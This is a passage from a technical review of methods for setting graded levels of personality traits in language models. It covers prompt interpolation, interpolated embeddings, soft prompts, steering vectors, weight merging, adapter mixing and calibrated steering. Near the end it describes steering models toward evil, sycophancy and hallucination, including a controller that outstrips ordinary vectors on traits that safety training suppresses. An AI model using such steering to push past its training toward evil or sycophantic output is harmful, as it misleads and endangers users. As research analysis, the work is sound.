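The Big Five experiment behind that finding is weaker evidence for interpolation than it first appears. Yeh and colleagues split each trait's 24 items in half by facet. The prompt described a person as low, middle or high in the trait and included sample answers to one half, and the model then answered the other half. There are 20 ways to choose three facets out of six, so each trait had 20 pairs of target and trait score. The reported correlations range from 0.69 for openness to 0.83 for conscientiousness and extraversion. According to the table's caption, these are rank correlations between the targets and the model's answers, but according to the text, they are linear correlations between $\lambda$ and the trait score, so it is unclear what they show.

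The second prompt in the interpolation was a control prompt with irrelevant opinions, such as the belief that pineapple belongs on pizza, rather than a description of the opposite end of the trait. As $\lambda$ rose, the model's answers agreed more closely with the target profile. This shows that $\lambda$ controls how strongly a prompt acts, but not that a point halfway between an introverted prompt and an extraverted one gives a moderately extraverted character.

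Mixture decoding used values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, which stay between the two prompts, while contrastive decoding used values from −10 to 0. If $\lambda = -1$ already reproduces the control prompt, nine tenths of the contrastive range lies beyond that prompt, so the two formulas were not compared over equivalent ranges.

An experiment with opposed prompts provides better evidence. Yeh and colleagues used contrastive decoding, with $\lambda$ between −10 and 2, to generate a model's replies in economic games, then trained a small network to estimate $\lambda$ from the replies. The network's root mean squared error was 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the trait, compared with about 3.6 for always guessing the middle of the range. Intermediate settings therefore produce recognisably different output, although the network may have relied partly on odd wording at the extreme settings rather than on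 the trait.

All of these experiments varied one dimension at a time. Yeh and colleagues suggest extending the method to several traits by averaging the blended probabilities across traits, but this would reintroduce the weakness of mixtures. Sampling a token from the average of five distributions is the same as picking one of the five at random and sampling from it, so each token would come from a character with only one of the five chosen traits.

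### Turning a number into an embedding

The other place to interpolate is the input embeddings, where training can teach a model what the midpoint between two vectors should mean.

Samuel, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *CIE*, show the simplest version. The name stands for Control through Interpolated Embeddings. The method adds two learned vectors to the model, one for the lowest value of some property and one for the highest. For a requested value $c$, it computes a single vector between them:

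$$e_c = \alpha\, e_{lower} + (1-\alpha)\, e_{upper}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c_{upper} - c}{c_{upper} - c_{lower}}$$

If the property is length and the bounds are 0 and 200 words, a request for 50 words gives $\alpha = 0.75$, so the vector is 75% "shortest" and 25% "longest". The program places this vector after the user's instruction, and the model processes it like another token.

Samuel and colleagues tested CIE only on response length. They retrained three open-weight models on questions and answers of up to 200 words, with all lengths about equally common. For each example, they set the requested length to the actual length of the answer. They gave each model 1,000 instructions at ten requested lengths from 20 to 200 words. The table shows how often responses came within 10% of the requested length with CIE and with a prompt that asked for an exact number of words.

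| Model | Prompt | CIE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 14.8% | 62.7% |

The average length almost exactly matched the requested length at every setting. Interpolating along a straight line between two vectors therefore gave linear and calibrated control, by the definitions used here.

But linear interpolation does not fully explain the result. During training, the model saw thousands of medium-length answers, each with the matching vector, so it learned what the intermediate vectors meant. A real test of interpolation would be to train a model only on very short and very long answers, which Samuel and colleagues did not do.

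The CIE paper compares CIE with Ruler, an earlier method that gives each length its own token, and finds CIE more accurate. It attributes this to the continuous scale, which lets a model generalise between neighbouring lengths and so need fewer examples of each. If that were the main reason, CIE's advantage should be largest when examples are scarce. But on Llama 3 8B, CIE led by 1.3 percentage points with a quarter of the training data and by 16.3 points with all of it.

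The bigger obstacle to using CIE for personality is the labels. Length is easy to label because anyone can count the words in an answer, and 100 words is exactly twice 50. Samuel and colleagues warn that a property such as politeness or sarcasm would first need a meaningful continuous range, and that judgements about which examples belong where are fairly subjective. Extraversion has the same problem, because to train a model on the middle of the scale, somebody has to provide text or questionnaire answers that belong there.

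### FATE-5 and its invented answers

*FATE-5* gets most of its control from answers that a formula generates. Its basic design has a precursor in *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (2023), which used a separate network to turn a point in a continuous space of personas into vectors that steer a language model with fixed weights. *FATE-5* uses a Big Five profile in place of that point.

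The user supplies five numbers from 0 to 100, which a small encoder network converts into a soft prompt of 64 vectors. The encoder processes all five numbers together and can produce a curved path between low and high, so the interpolation is less constrained than the straight line in CIE. The first stage of training updates only the encoder and has two objectives.

The dialogue loss trains the encoder to make suitable replies more likely. It uses about 46,000 examples, each with a profile, a context and a reply. Roughly 30,000 come from a collection in which one trait is high or low and the other four are neutral. The other 16,000 are Reddit comments by people whose Big Five scores are known, and these supply the intermediate levels.

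The survey loss teaches the model to fill in questionnaires as a person with the requested profile would. Nobody has human answers for every possible profile, so *FATE-5* makes them up. For a target $b$ between 0 and 100 and an item on a five-point scale, the training answer is

$$\tilde{a} = \text{round}\left(1 + 4 \cdot \frac{b}{100}\right)$$

For reverse-keyed items, the answer is $\text{round}(5 - 4b/100)$. For example, an extraversion target of 75 gives 4 on every item that describes an extravert and 2 on every item that describes an introvert. The program generates 200 random profiles, pairs them with items from two inventories and trains the encoder to make these digits more probable.

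This rule is linear. Targets of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 correspond to answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so training builds in equal steps, measured in questionnaire points. *FATE-5* reports linear correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between target and trait score on two inventories not used in training. These correlations show that the model learned the rule and can apply it to unfamiliar questions. They do not establish whether language models represent extraversion on an evenly spaced scale, or whether the steps seem equal to someone talking to the model.

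Because of the rounding, every target from 38 to 62 produces the answer 3, so the survey loss trains the encoder on identical answers for a slightly introverted person and a slightly extraverted one. The loss effectively provides five levels per trait, and any finer control must come from the dialogue examples or the encoder's tendency to change smoothly between levels. A respondent who followed the rule perfectly on a five-point inventory would still have a root mean squared error of about 7.2 points. The reported errors of 8.9 to 12.4 are close to that, so the method can improve only a little without better training answers.

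The invented respondents in the survey loss are also more consistent than real people, and none of them mixes higher and lower answers on the same trait. Someone who averages 4 on a real extraversion scale will usually give some items a 5 and others a 3, for instance because they enjoy parties but dislike being the centre of attention.

Yet the control depends on the survey loss. Without it, model judges asked which of two speakers showed more of a trait were right 51.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the full method and 50% for guessing. The result comes from a single training run on Llama 3 8B, but it is striking because most of the dialogue examples show a clearly high or low trait. Apparently the encoder learned to express personality in conversation mainly by learning to answer questionnaires.

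Putting a soft prompt in front of a model makes its replies less natural, so a second stage of training corrects this. For each of 200 random profiles, the model writes five candidate replies. A larger model then rates how natural each one is, on a scale converted to 0–100, and estimates the speaker's profile. The reward for a reply is its naturalness minus the error in the estimated profile. A reply with a naturalness of 75 and an error of 10 therefore scores 65, higher than the 55 for a perfectly natural reply with an error of 45.

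*FATE-5* then uses the best and worst candidates for each profile to train an adapter by direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The encoder stays fixed during this training. Including the profile error also helps break ties between candidates. The judge's naturalness ratings have only five possible values, so without the error term most sets of candidates tied, and only 37 of the 200 profiles gave a usable pair. A model trained on those pairs wrote less natural replies than one trained with the error term.

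### Respondents trained on human answers

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, use real people's answers instead. They want synthetic respondents for trying out new questionnaires. Test designers need each trait score to go up when it should, but they also need to know which items go together.

The training data are 15,775 people's answers to a 50-item IPIP questionnaire, published online by an open psychometrics project. Factor analysis of these answers gives each person five scores, which measure how far above or below average the person is on each trait. A small network uses the scores to produce eight soft-prompt vectors and adjust adapters in the language model's last 12 layers. The model then receives one questionnaire item, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 5 are used as the probabilities of each answer. Training raises the probability of the answer the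 person gave.

Levels on this scale have a clearer meaning than a number out of 100. An extraversion of +1 is a position among the people who took the test, so a researcher can ask for someone unusually extraverted compared with them. Because the answers come from people and no formula forces the steps between them to be equal, the model can learn that respondents move quickly from 2 to 3 on one item and slowly on another.

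To create a population, Milano and Marocco draw random sets of five scores with the same averages and correlations as the human scores. They then sample each answer according to its probability. If the model always gave its most likely answer instead, two respondents with the same five scores would fill in the questionnaire identically. Real people with the same scores answer differently, and factor analysis needs that variation. Sampling also means that the same synthetic respondent gets somewhat different scores each time.

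The main test compares the structure of the synthetic answers with that of human ones. Factor analysis gives each item a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely the item follows it. Tucker's congruence coefficient measures how similar two lists of loadings are:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^H \lambda_j^S}{\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^H)^2 \sum_j (\lambda_j^S)^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_j^H$ is the loading of item $j$ in the human data and $\lambda_j^S$ is its loading in the synthetic data. Identical patterns give a value of 1. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 count as fair similarity, and values of 0.95 or more mean the factors are practically the same.

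Loadings can differ considerably even when their congruence is fair. Suppose four items have human loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0 on extraversion, and synthetic loadings of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The congruence is 0.90, although the third item, which is unrelated to extraversion in people, is a moderately good sign of it in the synthetic data.

Milano and Marocco trained on 30 of the 50 items and kept 20 for testing. They also tested the respondents on the BFI-2, an inventory with differently worded items. The table gives the average congruence over the five traits.

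| Respondents | 20 held-out items | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Trained, Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, scores as numbers in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, scores as words in the prompt | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The trained respondents reach fair similarity on new items and fall slightly short of it on the new inventory. Their similarity is well below that of the human halves, so the structure is recognisable but distorted. Neuroticism has the lowest similarity, at 0.74 to 0.76 on the held-out items. The average was 0.99 on items the model had trained on, so much of the match on those items comes from learning the particular questions.

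The language model itself contributes to congruence. When Milano and Marocco replaced it with a small network that received a numerical summary of each item's text, congruence fell to 0.40 on the held-out items and 0.28 on the BFI-2. Unlike a model already trained on English text, the small network could not identify a new item as being about sociability.

The comparison with prompting is less convincing because the only model prompted had 1.5 billion parameters, and prompts work much better on large models, as the Flan-PaLM and Llama 2 results showed. A fairer test would compare the trained respondents with a current model that receives the same profiles in words. The result shows that training can make up for a small model's weakness at following descriptions, which is useful to a researcher with one graphics card, but it does not show that embeddings are better than words in general.

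Congruence also leaves out much of what a user of graded control would want to know. It would not change if all the synthetic loadings were doubled, and it does not show whether a requested extraversion of +1 produces a score that far above average. Milano and Marocco found, for instance, that their models' answers were concentrated on fewer options than people's. Sampling more randomly brought the spread closer to the human one but barely changed congruence.

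### How much of the structure was put in by hand

Milano and Marocco admit that their design is partly circular. They calculated the five human scores from all 50 items, including the 20 held out for testing. They also gave the synthetic population the human correlations between traits, which partly explains why the correlations in the synthetic answers match the human pattern closely ($r = 0.95$). Finally, they used the held-out items to choose which version of each trained model to keep. The BFI-2 results avoid this last problem but still rely on the same five scores.

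They address the circularity by testing the model on four questionnaires, which measure grit (perseverance), self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. Neither the training data nor the correlations they supplied link these to the Big Five, so any link has to come from the model's understanding of the questions. In published research, grit correlates most strongly with conscientiousness, leadership with extraversion, self-esteem with low neuroticism, and procrastination with low conscientiousness.

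The synthetic respondents reproduced the direction of all four. However, Milano and Marocco point out that a very crude rule would too. The rule assumes that good qualities go together, so high scores on every trait except neuroticism predict more grit and less procrastination. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the published figures, compared with 0.87 for the trained model's predictions.

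They therefore ran a regression to estimate each trait's contribution with the other four held constant. In all ten trained models, conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership. The crude rule cannot produce this result. The expected trait was the strongest predictor of procrastination in six models and of self-esteem in five, so half of the test gave only weak support.

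For grit, they could also compare the synthetic respondents with 4,029 people who had answered the same questions. Grit's correlation with conscientiousness was similar in the two groups, at 0.56 in people and 0.54 in the synthetic respondents, but its correlation with openness was 0.08 in people and 0.37 in the synthetic respondents. A researcher who used the synthetic respondents to study grit would wrongly conclude that curious, imaginative people have noticeably more of it.

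## The view that levels should be set inside the model and calibrated

A soft prompt influences a model only through its input, while other methods change the model's activations or weights. People who favour these other methods look for an internal setting that strengthens a trait smoothly, then calibrate it against measured trait scores. They don't rely on the model to know what "a bit talkative" means, or expect the midpoint between two prompts to give a moderate character.

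Most published work covers only the first half of this plan. It shows that a trait gets stronger as the setting rises, but users still have to find a good value by trial and error.

### How to make a steering vector

Steering relies on a regularity in language models. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in activation space, so a push in the right direction makes the text more formal, say, or more anxious. A 2025 method called Persona Vectors finds the direction for a character trait automatically. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied it to the Big Five in four steps:

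1. A strong language model reads a description of the trait. It writes five pairs of opposed instructions (one encourages the trait, the other discourages it), 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a rubric for scoring it from 0 to 100.
2. The model that the researchers want to steer answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, while a program records its activations.
3. The program subtracts the average "discourage" activations from the average "encourage" ones to get the steering vector.
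4. The model answers the other 20 questions while the program adds the vector, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the activations at one layer. A model judge scores the answers with the rubric.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) under the encouraging instructions and (1, 0) under the discouraging ones. The steering vector is the difference, (4, 2). If the unsteered model has an activation of (3, 1), halfway between the two averages, a coefficient of 0.5 moves it to (5, 2), the encouraging average. A coefficient of 1 moves it to (7, 3), beyond what the instructions typically produce.

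The coefficient is a distance in activation space, not a trait score, and later layers transform the shifted activations in ways that are far from linear. The judge's score is also limited to the range from 0 to 100, so even if the coefficient had a perfectly steady effect, the score curve should flatten at both ends.

A negative coefficient weakens the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using one to undo unwanted changes that training makes to a model's character.

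### Ten vectors and what their coefficients do

Feng and colleagues made a separate vector for each end of each Big Five trait, ten in all. The table shows the judge's scores for five of them.

| Vector | $\alpha = -1$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
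| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Control is nearly monotonic. For eight of the ten vectors, the score rises with every increase in the coefficient. The scores for the other two, calm and dependable, fall by about a point at the top of the range, which could easily be noise.

The steps are much less regular. From one coefficient to the next, the nervous score rises by 6.4, then 32.6, then 51.2, while the outgoing score rises most in the middle. Feng and colleagues report a linear relationship on a different test, for which they turned the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory into short scenarios and had a judge rate the steered model's responses from 1 to 5. The linear correlations were above 0.9 for most traits, but steps can be uneven even when the correlation is that high. The nervous scores in the table have a correlation of 0.95 with the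 coefficient, although the last step is eight times the first.

A bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the coefficient as a trait level is that the same value produces different amounts of different traits. At $\alpha = 2$, the model is almost as outgoing as the rubric allows but barely self-interested. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training, which taught it to resist selfishness and made it calm and dependable before any steering.

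Subtracting the vector for one end of a trait also has a different effect from adding the vector for the other end. Someone who wants a quieter character can subtract the outgoing vector or add the solitary one, but these are different directions. Adding the solitary vector at $\alpha = 2$ produces a score of only 62.4 on the solitary rubric.

In another part of the work, the model sets its own coefficients. Before each reply in a conversation, it predicts a value from −2 to 2 for each trait based on the situation, and the program ignores values from −0.5 to 0.5. In one example, this makes a food-truck owner with a long queue sound harried, whereas the unsteered model's reply was polite and orderly. But the units are uncalibrated, so a prediction of 1 will have a large effect for one trait and almost none for another.

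PERSONA's best-known result is an average score of 9.60 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for a retrained model. This is strong evidence that steering can make a trait obvious, but the benchmark gives higher scores to stronger expression, so the result isn't evidence about moderate levels.

### Several traits at once

Steering vectors for different traits can be added, and each trait would move independently if the vectors were perpendicular. Feng and colleagues found that the sum of the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

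However, the directions are only roughly perpendicular. The nervous and careless vectors point partly the same way, probably because anxious people in text are often distracted too. Requesting a nervous character therefore also produces some carelessness. Feng and colleagues argue that such side effects are predictable enough to tolerate.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, are more cautious about adding vectors. They want a slider for each trait, and their main concern is how the first slider affects the second.

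They find each direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell activations on high-trait text from activations on low-trait text. The classifier's weights, scaled to a length of 1, serve as the steering vector. Each trait gets the layer where the two kinds of text are easiest to separate, according to the Fisher ratio:

$$FR = \frac{(\mu_{high} - \mu_{low})^2}{\sigma_{high}^2 + \sigma_{low}^2}$$

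The numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' averages along the probe, and the denominator is the sum of their variances. If the groups have averages of 3 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the ratio is 4. If the variances are 2 each, the ratio falls to 1 because the groups overlap more.

When the extraversion slider acts at an early layer and the neuroticism slider at a later one, the neuroticism probe receives activations that the extraversion vector has already shifted. The probe learned its direction from an unsteered model, so that direction may no longer be right. Hoppe and colleagues therefore train the probes in sequence, so that each new probe has to find a direction that works whatever the earlier sliders' settings. The second probe learns from a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by the first vector at random strengths. The third learns from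 activations steered by both, and so on.

They tested this on Llama 3 8B with a character high in extraversion and neuroticism and low in agreeableness. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and it rises as the text becomes less fluent.

| Steering | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
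| Probes trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Probes trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Training in sequence clearly helps. The separately trained probes nearly tripled perplexity and hardly moved the traits.

Hoppe and colleagues also give each slider a safe range. The upper limit is the strongest useful setting that raises perplexity by less than 50% and lowers F1, a measure of answer quality, by less than 25%. The lower limit is the weakest setting with a statistically significant effect. This lower limit is a little arbitrary, because smaller effects would be significant in a larger experiment, which would move the limit down.

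The three-trait character uses nearly all of this allowance. Its perplexity is 46% higher than the unsteered model's and its F1 is 23% lower. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that every added trait reduces the safe strength of the others, so each slider's range depends on how the others are set. This would complicate calibration, because a curve measured for extraversion alone might not hold once neuroticism is turned up.

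They swept the coefficient for three of the Big Five traits individually and found that the trait score rose steadily within the safe range. They call the relationship linear but report no targeting errors, and a user still has to choose a coefficient without knowing what score it will produce. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) likewise searches a grid of strengths for a good balance between personality and performance on other tasks.

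### Scaling a change in the weights

The same arithmetic works on a model's weights. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, retrained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 dialogues for each end of each Big Five trait. They then subtracted the original weights from the retrained ones and added the difference back at a chosen strength:

$$\theta' = \theta_{base} + \alpha(\theta_{trait} - \theta_{base})$$

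Here $\theta$ stands for all of the model's weights. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the retrained one. Values in between give mixtures of the two, and values above 1 exaggerate the effect of the training.

Each of the ten vectors was tested at 20 strengths ($\alpha$) from 0.1 to 2.0. The correlation between strength and trait score was above 0.9, and agreeableness covered almost the whole scale, from 1.1 to 4.9. An earlier method that adjusts individual neurons covered only 3.0 to 4.2. The trait also kept growing beyond $\alpha = 1$. At 1.0, a disagreeable model expressed interest only in useful people, and at 2.0 it promised to discard them "like the trash you are".

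The scores at full strength show why the scaling number still needs interpretation.

| Trait | Low vector, $\alpha = 1$ | Original model | High vector, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 3.65 | 4.89 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.38 |

One unit of the low-agreeableness vector lowers the score by 2.91 points, and one unit of the high-agreeableness vector raises it by 0.45. A slider that joined the two at zero would be more than six times as sensitive on the low side as on the high side. For neuroticism, the high vector has the larger effect per unit.

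When Sun and colleagues set all five traits at once, the model followed instructions less well if the five strengths added up to more than 2, so they kept each strength between 0.1 and 0.4. The average correlation between strength and trait score fell to 0.58. It rose to 0.65 when they randomly dropped half of the changes in each vector and doubled the rest, which reduces the overlap between vectors.

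Prompts with adjectives and qualifiers did better than merging in the same test, with an average correlation of 0.83. The comparison is somewhat unfair to merging, because the prompts ranged from "a bit" to "very" while the vectors covered only a small part of their usual range, and a narrow range lowers a correlation. But the model could not tolerate a wider one. On word choice in a short self-description, the best version of merging and the prompts both had low correlations, at 0.30 and 0.29.

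Another weakness is that subtracting a low-trait vector lowered the model's score on that trait. If the vector contained only the trait, subtracting it should have raised the score. Sun and colleagues write that the scores did rise, but their own table shows a fall for all five traits, with agreeableness dropping from 4.24 to 3.60. The models also started to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. All ten vectors overlap because each includes the chatty style of the training dialogues along with its trait, so subtracting any of them removes some ability to hold a conversation.

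Contrasting examples can reduce this problem. If one teacher model writes two replies to each question, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, an adapter learns little from the style the replies share. Developers can scale such an adapter's weights, reverse their sign or add several adapters together, and Big Five scores move roughly as intended. A large total scale still damages a model's general ability, though apparently less in bigger models. The training procedure itself may also change how a model behaves, even when an adapter is trained to keep all five traits neutral, so a fair test should compare each trait adapter with a neutral one as well as with the untouched model.

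### Mixing adapters from the same training run

*Fusian* instead gets its intermediate levels from the training process. A model learning to be extraverted must first become slightly and then fairly extraverted, so the method saves an adapter after every training update and scores each one on a questionnaire.

The number of training updates is a poor measure of trait strength by itself. The adapter for "feeling", a Myers-Briggs trait, scored 61% after three updates and 51% after six. It reached about 96% by update 38 but didn't reach 100% until update 119. *Fusian* therefore discards stretches of training where the score fluctuates, then picks ten adapters whose scores are evenly spaced.

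A small network learns to mix the ten adapters. It receives a target percentage and produces ten positive weights that sum to 1, and the weighted sum of the adapters goes into the model. The model fills in the questionnaire, and the network receives a reward of $e^{-20d}$, where $d$ is the targeting error as a fraction, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the error is under one percentage point. An error of 5 points gives a reward of 0.37, while an error of half a point gives 0.90 plus the bonus. The reward is steep so that training still favors improvement when the error is already small.

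On Qwen3-14B, the results averaged over eight Myers-Briggs poles were:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 6.8 | 0.88 |
| Nearest saved adapter | 10.2 | 0.69 |
| Scaled personality vector | 11.4 | 0.62 |
| Number in the prompt (two versions) | 23.3 and 24.5 | 0.08 and 0.17 |

GPT-5 mini followed numbers in a prompt somewhat better than Qwen did, with errors of 15.0 and 22.4.

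For the "feeling" trait, replacing the learned mixture with a weighted average of the two saved adapters whose scores lay on either side of the target doubled the error, from 5.0 to 10.0, and lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.53. So even when two adapters have known scores, a mixture halfway between them does not reliably score halfway between. This suggests that weights do not provide a naturally linear scale.

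The headline error of 6.8 may make the method look more accurate than it is. The same 50-item questionnaires supplied both the training rewards and the final evaluation scores, so the network may have learned to hit targets on those particular questions. The targets also probably didn't cover the whole scale, since an error of 10 points and a correlation of 0.53 are very hard to get together if the targets run evenly from 0 to 100. Over a narrower range, even a constant guess would have a lower error. The comparison with scaled personality vectors is also uneven, because the mixture was trained to hit numerical targets, while the vector used a coefficient chosen by hand.

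The percentage measures how one-sided a model's answers are more than how strong the trait is. It is the target pole's share of all the points, where strong agreement with a pole earns that pole 2 points, mild agreement earns 1 and a neutral answer earns none. A model that gives 40 neutral answers and mildly prefers the extraverted option on the other 10 therefore scores 100% extraverted, the same as a model that strongly prefers it on all 50.

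### Why a coefficient needs measuring

Jin and colleagues argue most directly for calibration. A steering coefficient sets how hard the program pushes, but the result also depends on the trait, the model and the vector. They conclude that a coefficient has no behavioural meaning until somebody measures the behaviour it produces. The PERSONA scores support this conclusion, since the same coefficient gave nearly the maximum for one trait and very little for another.

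Their method, published in September 2026, has one part that learns to produce the trait and a separate part that measures how much of the trait each setting produces.

The first part is a controller that replaces the fixed steering vector. An ordinary vector pushes every activation in the same direction. The controller is a small network, written $v_\theta(h, t, c)$, that looks at the current activation $h$ and a written description $c$ of the trait and chooses a direction to suit them. It moves the activation in three short steps and recalculates the direction before each one:

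$$h_{new} = h + \frac{T}{3}\, v_\theta(h, t, c)$$

Here $t$ is 0 in the first step, $T/3$ in the second and $2T/3$ in the third. The strength of the trait depends on $T$, which Jin and colleagues call the flow time. If the network always gave the same direction $v$, the three steps would add up to $Tv$, which is ordinary steering with $T$ as the coefficient.

One controller handles seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination (stating made-up facts with confidence), optimism, impoliteness, humour and apathy. For each trait, it trains on 150 replies that a judge scored at 50 or higher. Each reply is paired with a random flow time between 0.5 and 2, so training does not link longer times to particular scores, and that link comes entirely from the second part.

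Calibration begins with 20 questions per trait, ten for fitting the scale and ten for testing it. The model answers each calibration question ten times at each of 13 flow times from 0 to 3, which makes 1,300 replies per trait, and a judge scores them all. Because the scores are noisy, the next step is isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never goes down.

| Flow time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
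|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 10 | 30 | 26 | 55 |
| Fitted score | 10 | 28 | 28 | 55 |

The scores of 30 and 26 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 28. Straight lines join the fitted points.

For each request, the program uses the curve to find the flow time that gives the requested score. The curve rises from 28 at time 0.5 to 55 at time 0.75, so a request for 40 gives a flow time of $0.5 + 0.25 \times 12/27 = 0.61$. The curve is flat at 28, so for a request of 28 the program uses the lowest time that gives that score, 0.25. Scores of 5 and 80 are outside the curve's range, so the program marks them as unreachable before any testing instead of substituting the nearest reachable score.

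Marking unreachable requests is a small feature that most other methods should copy. Someone who types "80" into a prompt gets a character even if the model can't go that high, and gets no warning. However, isotonic regression assumes monotonic control and can't test for it. If a trait did weaken at high strengths, the fitted curve would show a plateau instead of the decline.

### How close calibrated requests come

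The table shows results on the test questions for sycophancy in Qwen3-8B and humour in Llama-3.1-8B. Coherence is a second judge score, from 0 to 100, for how intelligible the replies are.

| Request | Qwen sycophancy: time | Score | Coherence | Llama humour: time | Score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 12.9 | 88.9 | 0.36 | 9.3 | 86.2 |
| 40 | 1.11 | 37.1 | 90.0 | 0.47 | 34.1 | 85.2 |
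| 60 | 1.49 | 56.3 | 92.1 | 0.66 | 64.4 | 79.9 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 80.5 | 92.9 | 2.59 | 79.3 | 68.4 |

The sycophancy scores, which miss their targets by 3.55 points on average, rise in fairly even steps of 24, 19 and 24 points.

Calibration didn't help much here, because Qwen's sycophancy happens to rise at a fairly steady rate with flow time. Interpolating between the measured points suggests that spacing the four flow times evenly from 0.40 to 2.20 would have given scores of about 13, 33, 60 and 80.

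In Llama, by contrast, the humour score rises 55 points as the flow time increases by only 0.3, and the last 15 points require a further increase of 1.9. Evenly spaced times would have given scores of roughly 9, 68, 74 and 79, with nothing between hardly funny and very funny, whereas calibrated times cover the middle of the scale.

Over all seven traits, four requests each make 28 per model.

| Model | Mean error | Reachable | Also coherent | Also within 10 points |
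|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 22 | 19 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.7 | 14 | 13 | 10 |

"Coherent" means the replies averaged at least 75 for coherence. The last column is a count from Jin and colleagues' individual results. It gives a less favorable picture than the mean errors, which leave out every request that the method declined. Gemma has the lowest mean error partly because its mean covers only half of the requests. Altogether, 40 of the 84 requests were reachable, coherent and within ten points of the target.

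Even so, these errors are much smaller than the 20-point error that a constant score of 50 would give over all four requests. The estimates are also rough, because each trait had only ten test questions. The 95% interval for Qwen's mean error runs from 5.5 to 11.1.

Most unreachable requests are for scores that are either too high or too low for the controller. Some are above the highest score it can produce, such as an evil score of 60 or 80 in Llama. Others are below the model's score without steering, and the controller can only raise scores. Only one optimism request was reachable in each model. No hallucination request was reachable in Gemma, presumably because even the unsteered model scored above 80 on questions about things that don't exist. A controller that could also lower scores would make some of these low requests reachable.

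The largest misses were for hallucination, where Llama scored 38 when the request was 20 and Qwen scored 61 when it was 80. They show how much accuracy depends on the questions, since a curve fitted on ten questions about invented products and events may not suit ten others. Llama missed low requests by 10.2 points on average and the rest by 4.5. Several of its curves climb steeply at the start, so a slight difference between the two sets of questions has a large effect there.

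### What the controller adds

The results roughly separate the benefit of calibration from that of the new controller. Jin and colleagues also calibrated an ordinary steering vector in Qwen for the three traits they treat as central (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The calibrated vector reached 9 of 12 requests with a mean error of 8.2, while a further-trained version of the controller reached 11 of 12 with a mean error of 6.2, though the two averages cover different requests. On 17 requests that both methods could reach in Llama, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, accuracy did not differ significantly, but the controller's replies scored 13 points higher for coherence.

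So a plain steering vector becomes reasonably accurate once somebody calibrates it. The controller's advantage is that it can go further before the text falls apart. With coherence at 75 or more, the strongest average expression of the three central traits was:

| Model | Steering vector | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.2 | 86.0 |

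In Qwen and Gemma, the gain comes almost entirely from one trait, evil, whose score in Qwen rises from 3.3 to 71.5. The ordinary vector does better than the controller on hallucination, at 98.7 against 88.1, and also on humour in Qwen and optimism in Gemma. The controller seems most useful for traits that a model's training has taught it to avoid, so a developer who wants a slightly funnier assistant may not need it.

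The coherence limit doesn't always hold on new questions. Jin and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept coherence at 75 on the calibration questions, then checked it on the test questions. The limit held for one of the three central traits in Llama, two in Qwen and all three in Gemma. A safe range set this way therefore needs a margin. Coherence is also a fairly weak test, because a reply can be intelligible and still sound unnatural.

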